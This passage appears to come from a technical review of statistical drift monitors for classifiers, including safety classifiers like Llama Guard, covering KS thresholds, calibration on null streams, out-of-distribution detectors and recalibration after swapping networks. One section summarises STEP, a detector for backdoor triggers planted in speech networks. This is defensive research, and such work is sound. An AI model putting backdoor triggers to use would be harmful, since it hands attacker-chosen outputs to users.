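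This also reduces detection power. If a shift raises the share of zeros from 10% to 25%, a monitor with the textbook threshold raises an alarm on about 20% of windows. With a threshold set at a difference of 0.09, the monitor would detect the same shift about 90% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 5% on this network. A team that moved from a network without ties to this one would probably notice that the alarms had stopped, but not that the monitor was missing shifts.

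Leong found that an earlier version of the monitor mishandled ties between the window and the reference set, which inflated the KS statistic. The error mattered because many safety scores on harmless prompts are tied near 0. Leong corrected the code and repeated all 800 runs, 200 for each of four networks. Two of the networks, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are encoders, which read a text and classify it, and the other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are decoders, language models that generate text.

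The alarm time changed in 92 runs: 52 on Llama Guard, 38 on ShieldGemma, 2 on DeBERTa and none on Text-Moderation. The average latency barely changed. A team that had tested this code only on Text-Moderation would have found nothing wrong.

### More coordinates need a higher threshold

Some monitors run a separate KS test on every coordinate of the embedding and raise an alarm if any test exceeds the threshold. With *d* coordinates, the Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by *d*, so the threshold becomes

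$$\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\frac{2d}{\alpha}}\;\sqrt{\frac{m+n}{mn}}.$$

For samples of 100 and an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.321 with the 768 coordinates of Leong's two encoders and 0.347 with Llama Guard's 4,096. It rises by only 8% because it depends on the number of coordinates through the square root of a logarithm.

However, an 8% error in the threshold can change the bound on the overall false-alarm rate by far more than 8%. If a team keeps the threshold of 0.321 after moving from 768 coordinates to 4,096, each test still has a false-alarm probability of 0.05/768, but there are now 4,096 tests, so the bound rises from 5% to 27%. If the team instead moves from 4,096 coordinates to 768 without changing the threshold, the bound drops to about 0.9%, and the monitor has less power to detect real shifts than it would at 5%.

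These figures are upper bounds. Bonferroni holds whatever the relationship between the coordinates, and if they were independent, the 27% would be about 23%. If many coordinates rise and fall together, the monitor is in effect running far fewer tests, and the true rate can be much lower. How strongly the coordinates move together is another property of the network, so even two networks with embeddings of the same length may have different false-alarm rates under the same correction. (With only 100 inputs per sample, the formula is also rough this far into the tail.)

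A monitor that tests a single score avoids this problem, and its threshold stays at 0.192. Moving from a single score to an embedding therefore changes the threshold much more than moving from a short embedding to a long one.

### Testing after every input

Each calculation so far has covered a single window. When a monitor tests after every input, as Leong's does, whether it ever raises an alarm depends on the largest value in the whole stream.

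Consecutive windows of 100 inputs share 99 of them, so their statistics are nearly equal. Three hundred such tests produce far fewer false alarms than 300 independent tests would, but more than one test does. The right threshold depends on the length of the stream, the size of the window and the overlap between windows. No simple formula gives it, so Leong calibrated on simulated streams. If scores are independent and don't tie, the largest KS statistic in a stream depends only on the order of the scores, so the threshold carries over to another network as long as these settings and the size of the reference set stay the same.

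Leong's results show how far continual testing can move the threshold. For a single test with two samples of 100 and a 3% false-alarm rate, the formula gives 0.205. Leong's calibration for DeBERTa gave 0.292, which a single test would exceed by chance about once in 2,500 windows. With windows and reference sets of 200, Llama Guard's threshold was 0.163, much closer to the single-test value of 0.145. At that window size, testing starts only after the first 400 inputs, so a null stream of 500 allows about 100 tests, and any two of their windows share at least half their inputs. This overlap may not fully explain the smaller gap, because the two networks' scores may also tie to different degrees. Calibrating on 100 tests does not establish how often the threshold would produce false alarms over a month of traffic.

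The size of the reference set matters more when monitoring a stream than in a single test, because an unrepresentative set distorts the comparison with every window, and small sets are more often unrepresentative. When Leong enlarged DeBERTa's reference set from 100 scores to 500, the threshold fell 36%, from 0.292 to 0.187, while the formula for a single test predicts a fall of 23%. Part of the fall is probably artificial, since Leong calibrated the second threshold on windows drawn from the same 500 scores as the reference set, which match it better than new traffic would.

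A further complication is that neighbouring inputs in real traffic resemble each other. Suppose prompts arrive in sessions of four and a network gives all four prompts in a session the same score. A window of 100 then contains only 25 independent scores, and so does a reference set of 100. At the threshold of 0.192, a single test has a false-alarm rate of about 70% instead of 5%.

Another network might give the four prompts unrelated scores, in which case its false-alarm rate would be the intended 5%. On the same traffic, a network that responds mainly to the topic of a conversation would give more closely related scores than one that responds to the wording of each message. Calibrating on prompts in random order would hide this difference, because shuffling breaks up the sessions.

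### Fifty null streams leave a lot to luck

A team can deal with all of these problems at once by running the new network on null streams and setting the threshold from the results, as Leong did. However, 50 streams give a poor estimate of the threshold.

Take the second-largest of the 50 maxima as the threshold, which is close to Leong's 97th percentile. Call the true false-alarm rate *p*, the chance that a new null stream exceeds this threshold. It is at most *x* exactly when at least two of the 50 calibration maxima fall in the top share *x* of the null distribution of maxima. If the streams are independent, the probability of that is

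$$P(p\le x)=1-(1-x)^{50}-50x(1-x)^{49},$$

which is the cumulative distribution function of a Beta(2, 49) distribution. Its mean is 2/51, or 3.9%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 0.5% and 10.6%. So a team that follows this recipe and aims for 3% may get one false alarm in 200 streams or one in 10, and the calibration data can't tell it which.

The calculation uses only the ranks of the maxima, so it applies to any distance on any network, as long as the maxima don't tie. The true false-alarm rate therefore has the same probability distribution on every network, but its value varies from one calibration to the next. If a team calibrates two networks separately in this way, one will have a true false-alarm rate at least twice the other's about half the time. With four networks, the highest rate will be nearly five times the lowest, or more, almost half the time. Leong measured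 a spread of about that size across the four classifiers, from 2% to 9.5%, but did not test whether noise in the thresholds explains it.

The noise was probably greater than the Beta distribution implies, because Leong's null streams were not independent. They came from a single pool of 1,000 harmless prompts, started 50 prompts apart, and ran for up to 500 prompts. Only two streams of 500 fit into the pool without sharing prompts. Fifty overlapping streams contain much less information than 50 separate ones, and if the pool happens to be unusual, the maxima are all too high or all too low.

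Using more streams narrows the 95% range only slowly. With 500 independent streams and the 15th-largest maximum as the threshold, the range is roughly 1.7% to 4.7%, but this requires ten times as much normal traffic for every network the team wants to monitor.

### Three training runs that differed only in their seed

Null streams show how one network's scores vary by chance, but not how much a second network differs from the first, even if the two have the same design. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates this difference by keeping the test texts fixed, so any change in the readings comes from the network. However, the monitor in that experiment tracks a network during training, not the inputs to a deployed one.

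Wang trained three copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. Each copy trained normally for 300 steps and then for another 600, during which the monitor took a reading every ten steps. The monitor tracked five statistics of the embeddings, including a version of RankMe, which estimates how many directions the embeddings spread across. At each reading, it measured how far each statistic deviated from normal in standard deviations, subtracted 0.5, and added the result to a running total. It raised an alarm when a total became too large. It kept separate totals for rises and falls in each statistic, which made ten tests in all.

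Wang set the monitor's baselines and thresholds from two healthy runs and tested it on the third, repeating this so that each run was tested once. All three healthy runs set off false alarms, after 60, 460 and 450 steps, even though the thresholds looked generous at 12 to 20 standard deviations. When Wang deliberately damaged the networks, for example by training them repeatedly on the same eight examples, the monitor took between 10 and 60 steps to respond, so its slowest genuine alarm took as long as its earliest false one.

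The monitor misfired mainly because the runs differed from one another by more than each varied on its own. The RankMe reading was 814.2 in one run and 812.9 and 813.1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A difference of 1.2 is small, but it is 2.4 standard deviations, and the monitor added about 1.9 standard deviations to its total at every reading. At that rate the total passes 12 by the seventh reading. The alarm in that run came at step 60, about when expected.

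Measuring each run from its own starting point removes the constant difference. Wang tried this after seeing the first results, and one of the three false alarms disappeared. The other two runs still raised alarms, after 140 and 240 steps, because healthy runs also drift in different ways. For a score monitor, the equivalent step is to rescore the reference set with the new network. Wang's result suggests that rescoring is necessary, but that keeping the old threshold afterwards may not be safe.

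Part of the failure comes from having too little calibration data, regardless of seeds. With two calibration runs, the measured false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, but the monitor needed a rate of 0.5% on each of its ten tests to keep the total at 5%. If the threshold is the larger of the two runs' maxima, a third run from the same distribution exceeds it one time in three. In Wang's simulation with twelve independent statistics and two calibration runs, thresholds that had produced no false alarms during calibration produced at least one in 98.5% of new runs. A one-in-three chance for each statistic predicts 99.2%. A false alarm on every healthy run was therefore close to the expected result.

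A simpler monitor did better in the same experiment. It tracked the networks' prediction error on the fixed texts, with a threshold three standard deviations above the average of the two calibration runs. It raised no false alarms on the third run in any rotation, and it responded to the damage at least as early as the ten-test monitor in all but one of nine comparisons. So a threshold can carry over between networks that differ only in their seed, at least among these three, if the statistic is nearly the same in all of them. Wang's runs shared one architecture, one size and one dataset, but a replacement network usually differs in more than its seed.

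## What do experiments on image classifiers show?

In each of two studies, researchers ran the same window monitors on three image classifiers with different architectures. The monitors worked on every network, but the best detector varied by network, and the reported measures don't show whether false-alarm rates stayed the same. Tests of detectors that judge one image at a time cover many more networks, and they suggest that a network's training can affect detection as strongly as its architecture.

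### Seven detectors on three ImageNet networks

Bar-Shalom and colleagues used three networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks were ResNet50, MobileNetV3-S (a small convolutional design) and ViT-T (a small vision transformer). They split the validation images at random 15 times, each time using 49,000 as the reference set and applying the shifts to the other 1,000. Windows held 10 to 1,000 images.

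The shifts included noise, rotation, zooming out and adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes designed to make a network misclassify an image. They also included two sets of natural images: ImageNet-A, which contains images that classifiers often mislabel, and ImageNet-O, which contains images from outside the training distribution.

Four of the detectors applied KS tests or MMD to either the softmax outputs or the embeddings. Two simpler detectors used a t-test to compare the window's average confidence with the reference set's. One measured confidence by the top probability and the other by entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes.

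The seventh was the researchers' own method, coverage-based detection. It imagines a network that answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off. The share of inputs it answers is its coverage, and a shift that makes the network less confident lowers the coverage. The detector works in four steps:

1. Give every reference image a confidence score, equal to 1 minus the entropy of its softmax outputs, and sort the scores.
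2. Choose ten target coverages, starting at 0.1 and stopping short of 1. For each target, search the sorted scores for a matching cut-off $\theta_j$. Then use the binomial distribution to calculate a lower bound $b_j$ on the coverage that normal traffic has at that cut-off. The bound holds with 99% probability.
3. Measure the window's coverage $\hat c_j$ at each cut-off and average the shortfalls:

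$$V=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max(b_j-\hat c_j,\;0).$$

4. Use a t-test to decide whether *V* is greater than 0, and raise an alarm if the p-value is low enough.

*V* is similar to the KS statistic. Coverage at a cut-off is the share of scores at or above it, so each shortfall is roughly the vertical gap between the window's cumulative curve and the reference curve. The KS statistic takes the largest gap, whereas *V* averages the gaps at ten points and ignores those where confidence has risen. Stretching the scores leaves *V* unchanged because the cut-offs are based on the quantiles of each network's own reference scores.

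Checking coverage at ten targets can reveal shifts that one target alone might miss. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues fed 1,000 ImageNet-O images to ResNet50, coverage at the 0.9 target stayed above its bound and the largest shortfall came near the 0.4 target, so a detector that only counted very uncertain images would have missed the shift. The method is also fast because it stores ten cut-offs and ten bounds instead of the reference set. With a million reference images and a window of 10, it took about 0.0005 seconds per decision on ResNet50, while KS tests on the softmax outputs took 97 seconds.

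The table gives AUROC in per cent across the shifts. Each cell lists ResNet50, MobileNetV3-S and ViT-T in that order.

| Detector | 10 images | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, softmax | 61 / 71 / 62 | 73 / 84 / 85 | 87 / 89 / 82 | 89 / 92 / 90 | 94 / 95 / 88 | 99 / 96 / 95 | 100 / 100 / 98 |
| KS, embeddings | 72 / 63 / 68 | 68 / 65 / 76 | 81 / 77 / 82 | 75 / 72 / 81 | 76 / 84 / 81 | 84 / 86 / 76 | 86 / 79 / 84 |
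| MMD, softmax | 54 / 75 / 58 | 62 / 78 / 69 | 73 / 86 / 77 | 73 / 86 / 75 | 79 / 87 / 80 | 83 / 89 / 89 | 85 / 90 / 93 |
| MMD, embeddings | 75 / 67 / 61 | 79 / 66 / 74 | 87 / 72 / 82 | 83 / 75 / 80 | 83 / 89 / 82 | 83 / 81 / 78 | 83 / 82 / 77 |
| Average top probability | 56 / 58 / 67 | 72 / 65 / 78 | 71 / 86 / 76 | 77 / 86 / 89 | 84 / 93 / 91 | 87 / 96 / 97 | 88 / 98 / 99 |
| Average entropy | 64 / 52 / 69 | 73 / 64 / 79 | 74 / 85 / 75 | 80 / 87 / 89 | 84 / 93 / 86 | 87 / 96 / 93 | 90 / 98 / 97 |
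| Coverage-based | 78 / 80 / 89 | 88 / 80 / 91 | 95 / 94 / 94 | 93 / 94 / 95 | 97 / 95 / 97 | 98 / 97 / 98 | 100 / 99 / 99 |

For KS tests on softmax outputs, window size affected AUROC more than the choice of network did. AUROC was between 61 and 71 with windows of 10 images and at least 98 with windows of 1,000, while the networks never differed by more than 12 points at any given window size. KS tests on embeddings did worse on all three networks with windows of 100 images or more, and their AUROC never exceeded 86.

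The better input for MMD depended on the network. At 50 images, embeddings beat softmax outputs by 14 points on ResNet50 but lost to them by 14 points on MobileNetV3-S. A team that chose embeddings based on the ResNet50 results would have had the weaker monitor after switching to MobileNetV3-S.

Average confidence also carried over poorly. At 1,000 images, the average top probability gave an AUROC of 98 or 99 on MobileNetV3-S and ViT-T but only 88 on ResNet50. This may be because some shifts change ResNet50's individual class probabilities without changing its average confidence. On ImageNet-O, the average top probability gave ResNet50 an AUROC of just 42 even at 1,000 images, while KS tests on the softmax outputs reached 98 with only 50 images.

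Coverage-based detection was the most consistent method, with an AUROC above 90 on every network when given 50 or more images. Its settings also carried over from ResNet50 to the other two networks. Bar-Shalom and colleagues examined different numbers of targets and confidence levels only on ResNet50, and used the same settings on the other two.

### Which network is easiest to monitor?

Bar-Shalom and colleagues recommend ViT-T for small windows and ResNet50 for large ones. With windows of 10 images, coverage-based detection had an AUROC of 89 on ViT-T, compared with 78 on ResNet50 and 80 on MobileNetV3-S. With 1,000 images, the AUROCs were nearly equal, so they also compared miss rates, the share of shifted windows classified as normal at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal windows. For both coverage-based detection and KS tests on softmax outputs, the miss rate was 0.9% on ResNet50,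 2% on MobileNetV3-S and 6% on ViT-T.

The recommendation for small windows depends heavily on the detector, and also on the measure. With KS tests on softmax outputs and windows of 10 images, MobileNetV3-S did best and ViT-T was barely ahead of ResNet50. With windows of 20 images, coverage-based detection had its highest AUROC on ViT-T but its lowest miss rate on ResNet50 (30%, compared with 47% on ViT-T).

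Some of these differences are probably noise. A larger window of the same traffic shouldn't be harder to judge, yet the AUROC of KS tests on MobileNetV3-S embeddings fell from 86 at 500 images to 79 at 1,000. Differences of a few points between networks therefore mean little.

The choice of shifts matters more. On ResNet50, KS tests on softmax outputs detected ImageNet-A perfectly with 10 images, but reached an AUROC of only 71 on a slight zoom-out with 100 images. A different mix of shifts could easily change how the networks rank.

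The shifts also weren't equally severe for all the networks. Under the strongest noise, accuracy was 46% for ResNet50, 14% for MobileNetV3-S and less than 1% for ViT-T, so monitors on ViT-T may have had an easier task. Adversarial perturbations are usually computed from the network under attack. If that was done here, the three networks were tested on different images. The networks also differ in size, and their original accuracies ranged from 65% to 80%. With one network per architecture, there is no way to tell which of these differences made a monitor better or worse.

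Bar-Shalom and colleagues included unshifted windows to check for false positives, but neither AUROC nor the miss rates show whether a p-value cutoff of 0.05 would give a 5% false-alarm rate on each network. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, and the miss rates assume one that already passes 95% of normal windows.

Coverage-based detection would probably raise too many false alarms. By a rough calculation, a p-value cutoff of 0.05 would flag more than a fifth of normal windows of 50 images, instead of the intended 5%. One reason is that the bound $b_j$ applies to normal traffic as a whole, and the coverage of a normal window of 50 falls below it by chance almost half the time. Another is that the t-test treats the ten results from each image as independent, although an image that passes a high score cutoff must pass all the lower ones. The calculation depends only on how scores rank, so the excess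 should be about the same on any network whose scores have no ties. The excess doesn't affect the AUROCs, but a team using the method would need to set its alarm threshold from null streams.

### The same monitors on aerial photographs

Almansour and Tonguz, in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested software that a team could install on a drone. They started with ImageNet-pretrained copies of ResNet18, ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, and trained each for ten epochs on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs labelled by type of scene. To create a shift, they switched to photographs from AID or UCMerced, two datasets that other groups had collected independently, and kept only the classes that the datasets shared. Accuracy fell on every network:

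| Network | RESISC45 to AID | RESISC45 to UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

The monitors compared embeddings in windows of 16, 32 or 64 images. The Alibi-Detect library provided the KS test, MMD, the Cramér–von Mises test (which adds up squared gaps between cumulative curves, whereas the KS test takes the largest gap) and a test based on density differences. The NannyML library provided its own KS test and the Wasserstein, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger distances.

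On ResNet18 with UCMerced photographs, detection rates generally rose with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test had a high detection rate even with windows of 16 images, while the Hellinger distance detected few shifts in small windows. Almansour and Tonguz found that the same detector could behave differently on another network or target dataset, and that window size alone didn't determine its performance. They advise choosing a method by testing it under the conditions it will run in. A window size tuned on ResNet18 should likewise be retested before it is used on ViT-B/16.

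The KS test was the only test common to both libraries, and Alibi-Detect's version ran faster than NannyML's, although both used the CPU. These times exclude the wait for a window to fill, which may be much longer. Any two correct programs compute the same KS statistic from the same numbers. If they disagree about a shift, they probably differ in how they set thresholds or combine the tests on hundreds of embedding coordinates. A change of monitoring software can therefore look like a change in the network's detection power.

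The detection rates count only shifted windows, so a monitor that raised an alarm on every window would score 100%. Suppose one network has a detection rate of 90% and another 70%, but the first also raises alarms on 30% of normal windows and the second on only 5%. The first network's scores may not separate shifted windows from normal ones any better, and its threshold may just be too low. Likewise, a high detection rate in windows of 16 could reflect either a sensitive test or a loose threshold.

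*SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a study of language models that make decisions, calibrated every threshold on 200 simulated null streams, aiming for at most 5% false alarms, and then measured the false-alarm rate on fresh ones. A windowed KS test on the method's own risk score raised false alarms on 3% of fresh streams with Qwen3-0.6B and 7% with the larger Qwen3-4B, a difference that could be chance. It detected a full change of subject area in 97% and 99% of streams, respectively. It never detected a change in the mix of classes on either network, because each input still looked normal and the networks remained equally confident. These results cover only two sizes of one model family.

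### From single images to windows

Almansour and Tonguz also tried six detectors that judge one image at a time, again on ResNet18 with UCMerced photographs. The detectors' AUROCs were between 0.71 and 0.77, which the researchers call modest compared with the window monitors.

The two results are compatible, because small differences between individual images add up over a window. If a detector's AUROC for single images is *A*, the KS statistic between its scores on shifted and normal traffic satisfies

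$$\mathrm{KS}\ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-A)}.$$

The AUROC for the top probability was 0.724, so the KS statistic is at least 0.26. This is because, at every cut-off, the share of shifted images flagged can exceed the share of normal images flagged by at most the KS statistic, which limits the AUROC. With a large reference set and a 5% false-alarm rate, the critical value for a window of 64 images is about 0.17. A KS test on the top probability should therefore detect this shift in most windows of 64, even though the score only moderately separates individual shifted images from normal ones.

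When a shift is visible in individual images, a single-image test gives a lower bound on the KS statistic for each network. Researchers have run such tests on dozens of networks.

### Why one detector gave uneven results

The clearest explanation for uneven results concerns the Mahalanobis detector, which works on embeddings. It stores the average embedding $\mu_c$ of each class *c*, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how embeddings scatter around their class averages. For a new image with embedding $\phi$, it calculates

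$$d=\min_c\,(\phi-\mu_c)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c),$$

the squared distance to the nearest class average in units of the usual scatter. A large distance suggests an unfamiliar image.

Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, tested the Mahalanobis detector on 44 ImageNet networks. In one comparison, the detector did worse on the more accurate network. SwinV2-B, a vision transformer that processes images in local patches, had an accuracy of 87.1%, and a ViT-B/16 trained with a recipe called augreg had 84.5%. The detector was tested on NINCO, a set of images that belong to none of ImageNet's classes, with a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. It accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images on SwinV2-B and 31.3% on the ViT.

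On SwinV2-B the detector flagged 41.8% of the unfamiliar images and 5% of the normal ones, so the KS statistic between the two sets is at least 0.37. On the ViT it is at least 0.64. If all traffic switched to images like NINCO's, a monitor of this distance with a window of 100 and a threshold of 0.2 would reach its threshold after at most about 54 inputs on SwinV2-B and 31 on the ViT, ignoring sampling noise.

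Müller and Hein traced the difference to the lengths of the embeddings. The detector assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a normal distribution, with the same covariance for every class. In the 1,024 dimensions of a SwinV2-B embedding, that would make the lengths within a class nearly equal. On the ViT, the lengths varied about as little as the theory predicts, but on SwinV2-B they varied widely, both within and between classes.

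The detector then treats images with short embeddings as normal. The average squared distance from a training image to its own class average equals the number of coordinates, here 1,024, and comes entirely from the spread of images around that average. An image whose embedding is close to zero has a squared distance of about $\mu_c^T\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. This may be well below 1,024, in which case the detector would treat the image as more typical than an ordinary photograph. Plain images, such as a single uniform colour, often produce short embeddings, and the detector often fails to flag them.

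The remedy is to divide each embedding by its length before computing class averages and distances. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of individual classes departed from the shared covariance. Normalisation reduced this departure from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B and left it at 0.05 on the ViT, where it was already low. It consistently improved detection across the 44 networks. So some of the apparent differences in how well networks support detection came from an assumption built into the detector, and a team can remove those differences without retraining.

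Scaling all embeddings to equal length isn't always best, though. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* found that the detector could work well on one vision network and poorly on another that seemed similar. Its performance tracked two properties of the embeddings of normal data: how many directions they vary in locally, and how concentrated each class is along its main directions. Rescaling the lengths with an adjustable setting, chosen once per network, worked better than full normalisation, but the rule for choosing the setting from normal data didn't find the best value on every dataset.

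### Architecture or training?

Comparisons between architectures usually change the training as well. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared about 20 detectors on VGG-13, a convolutional network, and on a vision transformer. They trained VGG-13 from scratch but fine-tuned the transformer from a large pretrained one. They used four datasets of small images and grouped the shifts by how far the new images were from the training data. Their main measure is the probability that a classifier accepts an input and gets it wrong, averaged over all thresholds.

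Simple scores based on class probabilities were among the best at spotting errors on normal images, both on VGG-13 and on the transformer. For larger shifts, the results differed between the two designs. Class-typical matching, which compares an embedding with typical embeddings of each class, was among the best methods on VGG-13 but helped less on the transformer. Two other detectors stayed near the top on the transformer, one based on gradients and the other on how well the main directions of the data can reconstruct an embedding.

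Claros Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuning distorts the typical embeddings that class-typical matching relies on. If so, the cause is the training rather than the transformer design. Their experiment can't separate the two, because every transformer was pretrained and no VGG-13 was. They also acknowledge that the pretraining data may have included the kinds of images they later used as unfamiliar.

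There is less evidence from medical imaging, and it mostly concerns the choice of detector. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier summarise OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark in which Gutbrod and colleagues ran 24 detectors on tissue, endoscopy and brain-scan images. Detectors that used embeddings usually beat those that used probabilities, and methods that worked on everyday photographs often failed. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also report that Bungert and colleagues tested four biomedical datasets and found no sophisticated confidence score that consistently beat the top probability. A hospital replacing one network with another would learn more from a single shift test run on several networks with the same scans.

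The clearest evidence on the effect of training comes from experiments that hold the architecture fixed. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 single-image detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Among networks less accurate than the 76.2% achieved with the original recipe, detection tended to be better on more accurate networks, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above 76.2%, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.08.

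The decline was large for some detectors that modify a network's activations and absent for at least one that uses class probabilities. Krumpl and colleagues attribute it partly to recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which blend training images. These recipes narrow the range of the largest logits, so the values for normal and unfamiliar images overlap more. Replacing a ResNet-50 with a more accurate ResNet-50 may therefore make a monitor less sensitive, even though the architecture is the same.

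Müller and Hein's results include a similar case among transformers. DeiT3-B16 and the augreg ViT both use the ViT-B/16 design and were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, but their class variances departed from the shared covariance by 0.24 and 0.05 respectively. This gap seems to come from the training recipe alone.

Pretraining data also affects detection, especially for strong networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) evaluated 54 networks of many architectures. Detection improved almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75% accuracy. Above that, detection varied more, and pretraining data had a bigger effect among large, accurate networks. Krumpl and colleagues found a turning point at a similar accuracy for ResNet-50 alone.

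*ICONIC-444* (2026) compared ConvNeXt convolutional networks with and without ImageNet pretraining. Pretraining generally helped with the most unusual test images, but part of this benefit may be an artefact, because some of those images came from ImageNet and the pretrained networks had already seen similar data. One detector, GRAM, got markedly worse on one measure with pretraining. *ICONIC-444* also suggests that many detectors may suit ResNets best because researchers developed and tuned them on ResNets. If so, a detector could do worse on a new architecture even if the network's embeddings contained all the information the detector needed.

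Network size seems to matter less, at least within one family. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) compared small, base and large vision transformers that differed only in capacity. On shifted images, the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones by top probability was 0.846 for the small model, 0.854 for the base model and 0.856 for the large one. These scores measure error detection, so they provide little direct evidence about detecting a shift.

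Stronger networks may also make the choice of detector less important. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared the Mahalanobis detector with a more flexible one that uses local structure in the embeddings. No detector was best everywhere on older or smaller networks, but the gap between detectors almost vanished as DINOv3 image networks and Qwen3 language models grew larger. If window monitors behave the same way, moving between two strong networks should be easier than the results for ResNet50 and MobileNetV3-S suggest. Bar-Shalom and colleagues' networks were all small by comparison.

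None of these experiments trained different architectures of equal size in exactly the same way, so none isolates the effect of architecture. Almansour and Tonguz come closest, since they fine-tuned all three of their networks from ImageNet weights using the same procedure. But ResNet18 is much smaller than ViT-B/16, and the networks may have been pretrained on ImageNet in different ways.

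## How can a monitor be recalibrated for a new network?

To recalibrate a monitor, a team needs normal traffic and the new network, but no labels. The team scores the normal inputs with the new network, rebuilds the reference distribution, and sets a new threshold from the distances that arise by chance. Several methods put all distances on a common scale, with the aim of avoiding a separate threshold for each network. The best equalise false-alarm rates, provided inputs are independent, but none gives every network the same detection power.

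### The basic procedure

1. Score the old reference inputs with the new network.
2. Sort these scores into a new reference distribution and freeze it. For a monitor that uses MMD on embeddings, recompute the kernel width as well.
3. Cut other normal traffic into null streams as long as the period the monitor will run for, keeping the inputs in their original order. Run the whole monitor on each stream and record the largest distance.
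4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of these maxima. The 97th percentile aims at false alarms in 3% of streams.
5. Run the monitor on new null streams and count the alarms.

Step 1 requires the reference inputs because the old network's scores can't be used for the new one. A team that deleted the inputs to protect users' privacy has to collect new ones, and the new baseline will then include any shift that has already happened. In step 3, the traffic should resemble the traffic the monitor will be used on, since thresholds that Leong set with one source of prompts misfired on mixed traffic.

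Collecting one hundred month-long null streams would take more than eight years of normal traffic. A team could restart the monitor every day and calibrate on day-long streams instead, but a 3% false-alarm rate per day means about one false alarm a month. For the KS statistic, if scores are independent and never tie, the team can simulate null streams of any length with random numbers.

Step 5 is easy to get wrong. In Leong's experiment, the streams used to measure false alarms contained the same 500 prompts as one of the 50 calibration streams, so the measured rates are not an independent check. Reusing all 50 calibration streams would be worse, because the threshold is the 97th percentile of their maxima, which lies just below the second-largest. Exactly two streams would exceed it, however badly it suited new traffic.

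The check also needs many streams. To be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 3%, a team needs about 99 independent null streams without a single alarm. One of Leong's other detectors raised no alarm on 40 null streams, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 8.8%. (Setting the threshold from only 50 streams adds noise of its own.)

### Replacing only the reference

In *STEP*, an audio security study, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped a network and re-estimated only its reference distribution. They built a detector for backdoor triggers, which are sounds or subtle alterations that make a tampered speech network give an answer chosen by an attacker.

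STEP applies 11 mild distortions to a recording, such as added noise, and also mixes it with other speech at three strengths. It counts how often the network's predicted label changes. A normal recording tends to keep its label under mild distortion and change label when mixed with other speech, while a recording with a trigger often does the reverse. Two anomaly detectors, one for each kind of disturbance, learn the normal pattern from harmless recordings.

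The researchers first used STEP on an x-vector network trained to recognise speakers, then replaced that network with ECAPA-TDNN, which has a different architecture. They kept the distortions and settings the same and re-estimated only the reference distribution, by refitting the two anomaly detectors, the weight that combines them and the threshold. Average AUROC over seven kinds of trigger was 97.92% before the swap and 98.32% after.

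This is encouraging, but STEP checks single recordings for triggers, not windows of inputs for drift. AUROC also doesn't show whether the recalibrated threshold kept its false-alarm rate.

Results were less favourable on another task, recognising spoken commands. AUROC was 97.5% on an x-vector network but 92.6% on a convolutional network and 91.5% on a recurrent one. The change of architecture probably explains most of the decline, because AUROC on the x-vector network was almost as high as on the earlier task. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the decline to changing the architecture and the task together.

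### Dividing by the reference spread

The simplest common scale is W1 divided by the standard deviation of the reference scores. It takes almost no computation, but it assumes that the new network's scores are a straight-line function of the old one's. It is also unreliable on very confident networks when the reference set is small.

### Permutation p-values

A permutation test replaces the distance with a p-value. It pools the reference and window scores, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance, repeating this *B* times. If *d* is the observed distance and $d_b$ the distance after shuffle *b*, then

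$$p = \frac{1+\#\{b : d_b \ge d\}}{B+1}.$$

The samples from networks A and B are small enough that we can list every way to split the logits instead of shuffling them. Eight logits can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. On A, all 70 splits give a W1 of at least 1, the observed distance, so the p-value is 1. On B, every distance doubles, including the observed one, so the p-value is still 1. On network C, which separates the shifted inputs better, only 4 of the 70 splits reach the observed W1 of 2, so the p-value is 0.057. The p-value therefore removes the difference in scale between A and B but still reflects C's better separation. It also shows that eight inputs are far too few to detect this shift on A or B.

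The method works with any distance, including MMD on embeddings, but it assumes that inputs are exchangeable when there is no shift, meaning every order is equally likely. Independent inputs from unchanged conditions satisfy this, and Dolin and colleagues make that stronger assumption within each period they compare. Prompts that arrive in sessions don't satisfy it, so shuffling them one by one causes too many false alarms. The usual remedy is to shuffle whole sessions.

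The main drawback is computing time, which Ramdas and colleagues think is why people sometimes overlook such tests. A monitor that reshuffled 1,000 times after every input would compute 1,001 distances per input. Leong avoided this for an MMD monitor by shuffling only reference embeddings, 1,000 times, and taking the threshold from the results. This gives one threshold per network, with no further shuffling during operation.

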